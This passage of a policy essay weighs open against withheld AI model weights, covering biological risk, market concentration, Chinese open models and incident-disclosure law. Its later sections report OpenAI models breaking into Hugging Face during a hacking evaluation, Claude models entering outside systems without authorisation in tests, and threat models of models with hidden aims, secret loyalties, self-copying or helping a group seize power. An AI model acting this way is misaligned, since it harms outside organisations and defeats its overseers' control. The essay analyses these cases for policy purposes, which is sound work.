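The limited evidence suggests that open models are not far behind closed ones in knowledge. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it tested the larger version on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Zhang reports that gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading closed models, and that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot were about level with gpt-oss. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. By this measure, comparable open models already existed and the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss was small, though OpenAI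 still concluded that the release could add some biological capability.

A test on which the best models score almost as well as experts is a poor way to measure how much more dangerous the next model is. It also measures only answers, while making a virus requires a laboratory, materials and practical skill as well. A model that answers as well as an expert may be able to replace a textbook but not an expert colleague who can guide a project for months. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

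Open models have improved since gpt-oss. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did. Open-weight models may therefore already be able to replace recent closed models as a source of biological help, but overall capability is an uncertain guide to how much biological help a model can give.

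A head start works badly in biology because defence is slow. Suppose that developing and distributing a vaccine takes an average of three years, and finding a substitute for the withheld model takes attackers an average of one. By Commey's formula, a one-year head start would succeed about 18% of the time, and even a permanent one would succeed only 25% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, but no plausible head start would help vaccine makers as much as a month with Mythos Preview helped Mozilla.

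Withholding a model permanently is easier to justify in biology, because it hinders defenders less. Thousands of scattered volunteers maintain the world's software, and a developer can't easily find and vet them all. Far fewer organisations develop vaccines or watch for epidemics, so a developer could give most of them access without releasing the model more widely. Biology therefore looks more like Commey's reversed case, in which release mainly helps attackers.

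Substitutes in biology may also be easier to prevent. A developer can remove hazardous biological texts from its training data and still sell a good programming assistant, but it could hardly do so after removing code. If developers of open-weight models filtered out these texts, and filtering kept working as models improved, they could keep publishing their weights while closed developers restricted biological help to vetted scientists. But a single strong open model trained on the unfiltered texts would give attackers a substitute for the restricted models, and nobody could recall it.

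## Whether open release reduces market concentration

Ordinary businesses can use open weights, as attackers and defenders can, and advocates of open release expect this to stop a few companies from controlling AI. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), an article by an employee of the open-model developer Reflection, promises competition "at every layer", from chips to applications. That promise is too broad, because publishing weights gives other companies a finished model for free, which helps only those that were held back by not having one.

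### Where open weights can add rivals

The AI industry has roughly four layers, and some companies, such as Google, work at all of them.

| Layer | What companies sell | What open weights change | What remains scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors for training and running models | Nothing directly, though cheaper models can increase demand for chips | Chip designs and factories |
| Cloud | Computing power and hosted access to models | Any provider with suitable chips can host the model | Chips, data centres and electricity |
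| Models | Trained models, usually as a hosted service | Others can adapt the model instead of training their own | Money and skill to train the next leading model |
| Applications | Products such as programming assistants | Product makers don't need a model developer's permission | Customers, data and distribution |

Open weights add the most competitors in hosting and applications. Taboga (2026) notes in *The Reaction of Financial Markets* that once DeepSeek published R1, the cost of renting chips limited what anyone could charge for using the model, because no single company controlled its supply.

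In the applications market, Windsurf lost most of its access to Claude because Anthropic controlled the model. Anysphere, which makes the competing programming assistant Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on weights from Moonshot AI, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Moonshot cannot cut off Anysphere's access to those weights. But open weights don't stop a larger company from buying a newcomer. Taboga lists Cursor's data on how programmers work among the assets that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gained through recent acquisitions.

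It is less clear that open weights increase the number of developers of leading models. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) rejects a fear among economists that AI resembles the railways, where one company can serve everybody more cheaply than several can. The comparison is based on the fact that training a leading model is expensive but answering a question is cheap, and that a company with more users collects more data to improve its next model. If the comparison were right, open weights would solve only part of the problem, because they spare other companies the cost of training the released model but not the next one.

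Open release makes it harder for a developer to recover its costs. Suppose a model costs $200 million to train and $1 per million tokens to run. If the developer can charge $3 per million tokens, it must sell 100 trillion tokens to recover the cost of training. If other companies hosting the model push the price down to $1.10, it must sell 2,000 trillion. A developer that publishes its weights therefore usually needs another source of money, such as a different product, patient investors or a government.

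Open weights have not visibly weakened the chip layer. Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026, while use of open models was rising fast. Taboga attributes Nvidia's growth partly to cheaper tokens, which led people to use many more of them. Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, warn that companies may extend their power from one concentrated layer into others. If models become cheap while chips stay scarce, that power is most likely to come from the chip layer. One of the four scenarios in Gahntz's *Who Wins AI?* (2026) describes a similar market, in which models are as interchangeable as crude oil but only companies the size of Exxon can afford to produce them.

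### Four ways to measure market share

Judging whether a market is becoming less concentrated requires knowing each firm's share of it. Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, considers revenue, tokens processed, downloads and web traffic, and concludes that comparable data covering the whole market are hard to find.

Economists often measure market concentration with the *Herfindahl–Hirschman index*, the sum of the squares of every company's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal companies score 1,000. With open weights, the result depends on whether one counts the companies that host models or those that develop them. If ten companies host the same open model and share its users equally, the market scores 1,000 for hosts and 10,000 for developers.

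Open-weight models process most of the tokens on two services that pass customers' requests to different models. On the gateway run by Vercel, a web-hosting company, their share was 56% in August 2026, according to *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026), and above 70% in October, according to heise online (2026). On OpenRouter, the venture investor Tunguz put their share at 69.1% in June.

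Large companies use open models less, but their use is growing quickly. Blake (2026) reports in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* that open models' share of tokens rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November among companies that use a gateway from the software firm Databricks. The World Economic Forum article cites an older estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that three providers accounted for 88% of such use among US enterprises.

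Vercel, OpenRouter and Databricks all sell ways to switch between models, so they benefit when customers believe switching is worthwhile. They also attract customers who switch easily. Their figures don't include a law firm that buys ChatGPT directly from OpenAI or a factory that runs a downloaded model on its own computers.

Tokens are also a poor measure of useful work. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that by November, AI agents sent 79% of OpenRouter's tokens, up from 19% a year earlier. An agent may reread its own work dozens of times during one task. Token counts also vary by model. Taboga reports that Kimi K3 wrote about 130 million tokens to complete a standard set of tests, compared with a median of 63 million for other models. A customer who switched to K3 from a typical model could use twice as many tokens for the same work.

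Closed models are still far ahead by revenue. In August, open models processed 56% of Vercel's tokens but accounted for only 14% of its customers' estimated spending, which implies that customers paid almost eight times as much for the average closed token as for the average open one. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* gives open models 20% of tokens and 4% of revenue, citing Mozilla, another advocate of openness. Those figures look more like the OpenRouter market of mid-2025 than that of late 2026. Spending estimates can also be wrong because companies negotiate discounts. Databricks, for instance, calculates its customers' spending from each provider's published prices.

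Download counts show who leads among developers of open models, but they don't cover the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face. It found that the shares of Google, Meta and OpenAI had fallen sharply as downloads shifted first to independent developers and communities and then, in 2025, to Chinese companies. The study raises the possibility that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen are becoming the new dominant suppliers. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead.

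A student may download a model for an experiment, or a company may download one to build a large business. Airbnb can download a Qwen model once and use it for tens of thousands of conversations a day.

Measured by web traffic, the market has become less concentrated, but not because of open weights. ChatGPT's share of visits to AI websites fell from 77.43% to 56.72% in a year, while Google's Gemini rose from about 6% to 25.46%, according to Similarweb figures in TokenFeed's *ChatGPT's market share is declining and the others are delighted*. Both services are closed, and TokenFeed attributes much of Gemini's growth to Google steering Android users towards it. If all the other sites were tiny, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index would have fallen from about 6,030 to 3,870, which is still above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 US merger guidelines. These figures leave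 out businesses that connect their software directly to a model.

Thomas thinks that where market shares can't be measured well, competition authorities should look directly at how competition works. *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (Aoki, 2026) proposes a dashboard that tracks, among other things, how easily companies enter and grow, how easily customers switch, and who can get essential inputs. This is a better way to judge how open weights affect competition than any single market share, since a closed developer with a large share may still have to keep its prices down if its customers could leave.

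### What investors expected

Share and bond prices show what investors expect from open releases. Björkegren compared 24 closed releases with 23 open ones and found that long-term US interest rates fell around the closed releases and rose around the open ones. Björkegren estimated the average change in yields for each day around a release, allowing for the general trend and for releases close together, and then added up the changes. Corporate bonds followed a similar pattern. The pattern was the same for Chinese and non-Chinese open models.

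One possible explanation is that open models lead more companies to borrow to build their own AI systems, which would push interest rates up. This would fit the claim that open weights spread economic activity more widely, but bond yields depend on expectations about the whole economy, so they are weaker evidence of any company's market power than share prices would be. Björkegren found some signs that the shares of American technology companies closely associated with AI did worse around open releases than closed ones, but the results were too noisy for much confidence.

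Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, studied share prices around two Chinese releases, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3. The table shows how some prices changed from the first day of each period to the last.

| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, an index of large US companies | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | −4.2% | −6.5% |
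| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer | No data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI, also called Z.ai | No data | −35.1% |

The overall fall was the same, but different companies lost the most. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview, and reported very low training costs. If others could build equally good models so cheaply, the world might need fewer chips, which would explain Nvidia's fall. Kimi K3 cost $15 per million output tokens. Running a standard set of tests cost $2,437 on Kimi K3, $3,443 on GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 on Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3 was also the slowest of the models Taboga compared. Investors learned from its release that there was another strong supplier, but not that AI could be made much more cheaply.

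Two events can't prove much, and Taboga doesn't claim that the releases caused these movements. Companies were reporting their earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also revaluing chip companies and reacting to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Still, Zhipu, which had made the highest-scoring open-weight model before K3, lost more than a third of its value in two days that July. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop open models, fell only slightly, probably because they have large businesses besides AI.

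A new open model may do the most damage to other developers that depend on selling models. In the short run, this is competition working as it should. But if weaker developers go out of business, the survivors will be large companies that can afford to give models away, and the market may become more concentrated.

### Why buyers still pay more for closed models

Taboga attributes the higher prices of closed models to customers buying a service, of which the weights are only one part. Downloading weights doesn't provide the other parts. A programming assistant, for example, also needs software that gives the model the right files, lets it run code, and handles its mistakes, as well as enough chips to answer quickly. A bank may also want a supplier that promises to protect its data and can be sued if something goes wrong.

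Moonshot itself showed how much chips matter. Within days of K3's announcement, it stopped accepting new subscribers because it couldn't serve them all.

Customers also have to spend time and money to switch models. Their staff may have connected the old model to dozens of internal systems and tested their instructions on it. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter between May and September 2025, when closed models had about 80% of the traffic even though switching there is fairly easy. Open models performed about 90% as well as closed ones and cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens, compared with $1.86. The study estimated that the world could save around $25 billion a year by using open models more. That estimate may be too high, because the missing 10% of performance could be what a customer most needs, and because a cheaper model may require more supervision.

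These barriers have proved weaker than they looked. The share of OpenRouter's traffic going to the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% in January 2026 to 23% in July. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and expected to save several million dollars. But use of the four companies' closed models still almost tripled in those six months, from 4.6 to 13.2 trillion tokens a week, because the total market was growing so fast.

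In a survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. However, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. Developers complained more often about infrastructure costs (27%) and maintenance (24%) than about poor performance (17%). Mozilla favours open models, so its evidence about their weaknesses is more convincing than its evidence about their popularity.

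Open models can also benefit people who never use them. Patience (2026), in *Edition 15* of a newsletter on AI, argues that they limit what closed developers can charge even if they win few customers. A company that can credibly threaten to switch to Kimi may get a discount from Anthropic, and that discount would not show up in any measure of market share.

It is hard to tell from average prices whether open release reduces market concentration. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the average price per token on Vercel's gateway fell by 23.2% in August. But the average also falls when customers move to cheaper models. Given the price difference implied by Vercel's figures, a rise in open models' share from 38% to 56% would explain the whole fall even if no company cut its prices. That shift would save customers money, but it wouldn't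 show that closed developers had lost their power to set high prices. Better evidence would be cuts in the prices of particular closed models soon after comparable open ones appeared.

Mozilla reports that in August DeepSeek raised the price of its models' output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, the first such increase by an open developer. When a model's weights are open, other hosts can offer it at a lower price if they can run it for less. But they may be unable to undercut DeepSeek if it had been charging less than it cost to run the model.

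### Open release as a business strategy

Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) compares open release to the early consumer internet, when Google gave away email and Facebook gave away a social network while making money from people's attention. A company can give away a model if free models help it sell something else. Nvidia publishes open models called Nemotron, and it tends to sell more chips when people use any model more. A cloud company can earn money by hosting models that others trained.

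In October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder, a closed model, and three days later published the weights of Muse Spark Open. Patience notes that Meta makes no money directly from either. But Meta earns its money from advertising, and it benefits if it doesn't have to depend on a competitor's model.

Software companies used the same strategy in the 1990s and 2000s. Taboga recounts that Microsoft was at first hostile to the free operating system Linux but later offered it on its cloud service, and that Amazon built a business on free databases it didn't own. Free software made it cheaper to start internet companies, which then bought other products, including databases and computing power. Profits moved to whoever controlled something customers still had to pay for. Taboga expects the same in AI. But volunteers could write a lot of free software in their spare time, whereas training a leading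 model takes a lot of money, so open models depend much more on a few companies' plans.

A free model can also tie customers to its developer. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, using a two-period mathematical model. In the first period, a developer chooses its AI model's price and how open to make it, and another company adapts the AI model for its own users. As people use the product, the company learns to adapt that AI model more cheaply, which gives it a reason to stay with it when a competing one arrives in the second period.

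Openness can make the newcomer's model easier to adapt too, if what the company learned carries over. But the public may lose more in the first period than it gains in the second. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap". They advise companies to ask how much of their work would still be useful with a different model. Keeping test questions and instructions separate from any one model would help companies reuse that work.

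The cost of running a very large open model is another obstacle. Moonshot recommends 64 chips for Kimi K3, which would cost about $6,400 a day at the rate of roughly $100 per chip implied by Interconnects' estimate for Mythos. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens, so, counting only output, a customer would need to produce more than 400 million tokens a day before its own chips became cheaper than Moonshot's service. Most businesses will rent access from a host instead. Being able to choose between hosts is better than having one supplier, but the number of hosts depends on how many companies can get enough chips.

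Smaller models reduce this problem. Patience reports that Muse Spark Open runs on two Mac Studios, which are powerful desktop computers. According to Mozilla, the best open model that fits on one server scored ten points below the leading model on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. The index is a combined score, on which K3 got 57 at its release. A small company can therefore own a useful AI system outright, though not one of the best.

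A developer can also stop publishing weights. This is easier than withdrawing a hosted service, because the developer breaks no contract with those using the weights for free. Those users keep the old model, but it falls behind newer ones. In China, the decision may not be the developer's alone. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that the government is moving towards a system in which companies could publish basic models freely, would need a security review for leading ones, and would have to keep the most sensitive ones inside China.

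China also has reasons to keep releasing models openly. Cheung and Wang explain that open release helps make up for a shortage of computing power and gives Chinese chipmakers a model to design for. In July, President Xi Jinping encouraged open-source AI the day after Moonshot announced K3, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Whether the strongest open models stay open thus depends partly on one government's industrial policy.

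### The House chairmen's report

Two Republican committee chairmen in the US House, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published an investigation of this dependence on 20 November 2026. They had begun it in April and asked, among other things, whether American businesses had to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), a press release.

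Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere are examples of companies that have used Chinese models. Airbnb runs adapted Qwen models on servers in the United States. One model handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had used 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. Anysphere had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's model, which the public learned only when an independent developer identified it.

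The chairmen found that Chinese models were popular because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. These models made up 41% of downloads from the leading site for open models over the previous year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The best American open model came tenth in a ranking the chairmen consulted.

In their foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairmen compare these models to equipment from the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers, many of them small and rural, bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked well. A House committee warned about it in 2012, but Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen fear that models will be even harder to remove, since people can adapt and rename them and build them into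 other products.

The chairmen also argue that the low prices won't last. Chinese developers are losing a lot of money even with support from state funds and subsidised computing, and some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The chairmen quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

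The chairmen accept that running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. But a model could still behave badly in ways ordinary tests miss. They cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned politically sensitive topics. That would be serious for a company like Anysphere, whose product writes code for other businesses.

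The chairmen also warn that an attacker could cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. They describe a series of break-ins at South Korean banks by an attacker using a Chinese hacking tool and a DeepSeek model. These are good reasons to worry about publishing such models, but much weaker reasons to stop Airbnb from using one, because criminals can download it whether or not Airbnb does.

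*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises several of the report's twelve recommendations. The chairmen want a national programme to build American open models, a standard for recording where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. They also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically and to bar them from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Bot Mutiny reports that the federal ban would have a narrow exemption process.

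### Competition or a new dependence

Relying on a downloaded model is only partly like relying on Huawei equipment. Phone network operators need the manufacturer for repairs and spare parts, and they have to send people up towers to replace the equipment. A downloaded model keeps working even if its developer shuts down or changes its terms. DoorDash said it could take up to six months to replace one model that was part of a larger system, but that it could stop using most of the others almost immediately. It uses 25 model families, so it doesn't depend heavily on any single developer.

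Chinese developers also compete hard with each other, as the fall in Zhipu's share price suggests. For an American business, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu are all possible suppliers, and they all put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic. But the Chinese government has power over all four, so choosing among them still means depending on one country. If Beijing ordered them to stop publishing their best models, customers would lose all four as future suppliers at once.

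Users who had to move from the best Chinese open model to the best American one would at first lose about twelve weeks of progress, based on the lags Raschka measured in early December. The longer-term loss could be greater, because American companies would have less reason to publish good models or keep their prices low. However, users would keep the models they had already downloaded, and American open models could attract former users of Chinese ones.

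An "AI bill of materials" would help with this, because a business can prepare to replace a model only if it knows that the model is there. It would do little harm to competition. A ban on Chinese models would protect sensitive government work, but it would harm competition more by removing some of the cheapest suppliers, to the benefit of closed American developers. Taboga suggests treating a downloaded model on a trusted local server differently from a service run from China, and ordinary business tasks differently from sensitive ones. Under that approach, Airbnb could keep using Qwen to summarise support calls while a power company kept it out of the systems that control the grid.

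For businesses outside the United States and China, using both countries' models may be the safest choice. An American order cut European customers off from Claude Fable 5 overnight in June, and a Chinese order could cut them off from future Chinese models. An open model on their own servers gives them a fallback in either case. To depend less on both governments, they would need someone else to keep paying for new open models, with each generation good enough that customers wanted to use it.

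## What developers must disclose about models they withhold

A developer can withhold a model's weights and still tell people that the model exists, what it can do, how it performed in safety tests, what incidents it has caused and what the company uses it for. This information doesn't let outsiders run the model, so people who accept every argument for withholding weights can still want developers to disclose most of it.

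Disclosure matters most for internal-only models, because outsiders know only what the developer tells them about these models. Outsiders can test a hosted model if they have an account, or an open-weight model if they have enough chips.

### Secrecy as a political danger

In 2025 the non-profit Apollo Research studied the risks of internal-only models. A company's own staff usually get its best model first, sometimes with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than customers would get, and AI research is one of its most valuable uses. Amodei has said that AI writes about 90% of Anthropic's code. Apollo feared that a model with hidden aims could use its role in that research to influence later models. It also feared that a company could automate its research and get far ahead of everyone else without outsiders noticing, since it would not need to hire thousands of people or launch a product.

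Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, asked the same year how a small group could use AI to seize power. In the past, anyone planning a coup needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep the government running, and the coup could fail if enough of them refused. AI systems that could do their work would remove that obstacle. A leader could openly replace people with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could train a model to be secretly loyal to them and supply it to the army or the government. Or a small group could have sole access to a model that is much better than any other at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

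Secrecy helps with the last two of these methods, because nobody can check a model for hidden loyalties or prepare for its capabilities without knowing about the model.

This is a reason to disclose facts even about a model that criminals could not use to hurt anyone. For example, a president who secretly had the office-work model described earlier could use it to replace thousands of civil servants who might have refused an unlawful order.

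The argument is partly speculative. Nobody has shown that a current model could replace an army or a civil service, and no group can easily get sole access to the strongest abilities while several companies have similarly strong models. But outsiders can't tell whether one company has pulled ahead without facts about internal-only models. Companies can mostly keep those facts secret, and the public learned of Claude Mythos only because of a leak.

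The argument also affects whom developers should tell. Telling the government helps if a company is gaining too much power, but if the head of the government is the one trying to seize power, telling only officials who report to that leader could make things worse. Developers therefore have to disclose some facts to legislators, courts and the public too.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an automated attacker had broken into its systems. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI had been testing how well they could hack, with their usual safeguards turned down. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI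 later attributed the break-in mainly to an internal-only research model and called the incident the most severe of its kind that it had found.

Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it and reported it to law enforcement before anyone knew whose models were involved. OpenAI took about ten days to identify the problem, according to *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), an article by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya. The firm points out that keeping the weights closed did not prevent the harm.

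That is only weak evidence for publishing weights. If thousands of people could have downloaded the model, any of them could have removed its safeguards and attacked someone on purpose. But the incident shows that a model can harm outsiders before any of them can use it.

Anthropic then reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation during tests, and Meta disclosed a testing incident too, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* warned that silence from other developers, such as Google DeepMind and xAI, didn't prove they had nothing to report. Voluntary reporting makes companies that disclose incidents look more dangerous than those that don't.

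California already had a law on reporting AI incidents, but the state said this one fell below the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law, *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, stealing or tampering with a model's weights and a developer losing control of a model, count only if they lead to death or injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no actual harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

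KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That seems too broad, because the exclusion covers only deception in tests designed to provoke it, and OpenAI was testing hacking ability. The simpler explanation for why the law didn't cover the break-in is that it injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that legislators narrowed the bill before passing it. They restricted some categories of incident to cases of actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. An earlier draft would have made public companies' assessments of the risks from internal models, but legislators made them confidential. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED in July that he still thought it was strong. By September he was saying that Governor Gavin Newsom should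 have accepted his earlier, broader bill, Pho reports.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to models that are still in training or under evaluation. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI was the first major AI lab to ask for changes to the law. Its proposal covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The word "could" is useful because it would include near misses. But the proposal would leave out the kind of internal events Apollo worried about, such as a model sabotaging its own developer's research, or copying itself to a rented computer without compromising anyone's confidential information.

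### Reporting duties in America and Europe

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and describing how far outside evaluators were involved. They don't have to publish this report for a model that nobody outside the company can use.

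In California, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). They must state in the report whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

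Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* says that incident reports are exempt from public-records requests and that the office will publish only an anonymised annual summary. So a state agency may learn about the risks of a model that a company uses only internally, but voters probably won't learn which company it is.

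New York's RAISE Act is similar but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary. Developers must also state whether the incident involved internal use, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk information. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version left out third-party audits and whistleblower protections. Illinois has also enacted a law on the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

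New York's shorter deadline would have mattered in a case like Hugging Face's, if the law had covered it. California's 15 days begin when a developer discovers the incident, so a company that took ten days to recognise its own model could wait until the twenty-fifth day to tell the state. In New York it would have to report by about the thirteenth day.

The EU AI Act covers more kinds of harm, but it applies only if a developer has put its model on the European market. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model meets or will meet this threshold. It must also test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission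 has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more.

Under a voluntary code of practice that most of the leading American developers have signed, developers send the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards, normally before putting the model on the market. The deadline for a first report on an incident depends on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Developers publish summaries only where necessary to manage the risks.

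The Act's preamble says its rules should not apply to a model that a developer uses purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that only sorts a company's own files would be exempt. It is less clear whether a model that helps to train the company's next product counts as "essential" to it. If it does, the Act might cover much of the internal AI research that worries Apollo. If not, a developer could keep its strongest model exempt by never selling it.

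This distinction could have had an odd result in the July incident. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, so the five-day deadline could have applied to its part in the break-in, but the research model that did most of the damage might have fallen outside the rules.

| Rules | What the public learns | What a regulator or auditor learns, and when | Whether internal-only models count |
|---|---|---|---|
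| California's SB 53, in force | Safety frameworks, and risk reports on released models | The state: incidents within 15 days, and internal-use summaries about every three months | Yes, but only in what the state learns |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety plans and transparency reports | The state: incidents within 72 hours | Yes, in incident reports |
| EU AI Act and its code | A summary of the training data, and risk summaries where necessary | The AI Office: a risk report before release, and incidents within 2 to 15 days under the code | Unclear, and probably not if the use is purely internal |
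| White House accord, voluntary | Nothing specific about a model | An outside auditor and a committee of the company's board; no deadline for finishing an audit | Yes, during training and deployment |
| Amodei's November proposal | Serious incidents | Evaluators or regulators: sensitive details, and a risk assessment when training or internal use begins | Yes |

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

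On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. An internal team, then an outside auditor or evaluator, is to check that this monitoring works. A committee of independent directors receives the findings and makes sure the company deals with them. The accord creates no legal duties. Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

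The accord had no dates until December. The companies then agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for technical controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They would also aim to hold a board review by the end of January. The auditors had no deadline for finishing their work.

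The accord also doesn't say who counts as independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that a firm could help design a company's safety controls and then audit them, or agree to examine so little that its favourable report means nothing. She wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships, explain their methods and say what they did not examine. Her company sells audits of this kind, so it would benefit from stricter professional standards, but her examples are plausible. An audit report that only directors can read also gives the public little protection.

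Embedded evaluators could learn much more than an auditor who visits once a year. They work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, so they can see a model while it is still internal and ask the people who train it about recent problems. If they are present when an incident happens, they don't have to wait for a report on it. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

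If the evaluators can report only to the company, they are effectively internal advisers, and critics such as Karpf already doubt that they will stay independent of it. They would be much more useful to the public if they could warn a regulator about a serious risk without the company's permission and publish a short annual opinion on whether the company's public statements are accurate.

In November Amodei proposed making embedded evaluators compulsory for every leading developer. He also wants a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). This would close the largest gap in the American laws, which require a full public report only when a model is released. Developers would have to disclose serious incidents, while sensitive details would go to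 "independent evaluators and/or regulators". The "or" is a weakness, because a company could tell an evaluator it pays and not the government.

Amodei would also let the government block a release, a training run or an internal use if the risk to the public were unacceptable. He wants a defined procedure for such decisions, which the Commerce Department's June order lacked. He would let states go further than federal law in most areas, and would keep companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they had followed the rules (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Liability matters for disclosure because a court can order a company to hand over documents that no reporting law covers. But a victim has to know who caused the harm before suing, and Hugging Face didn't know at first.

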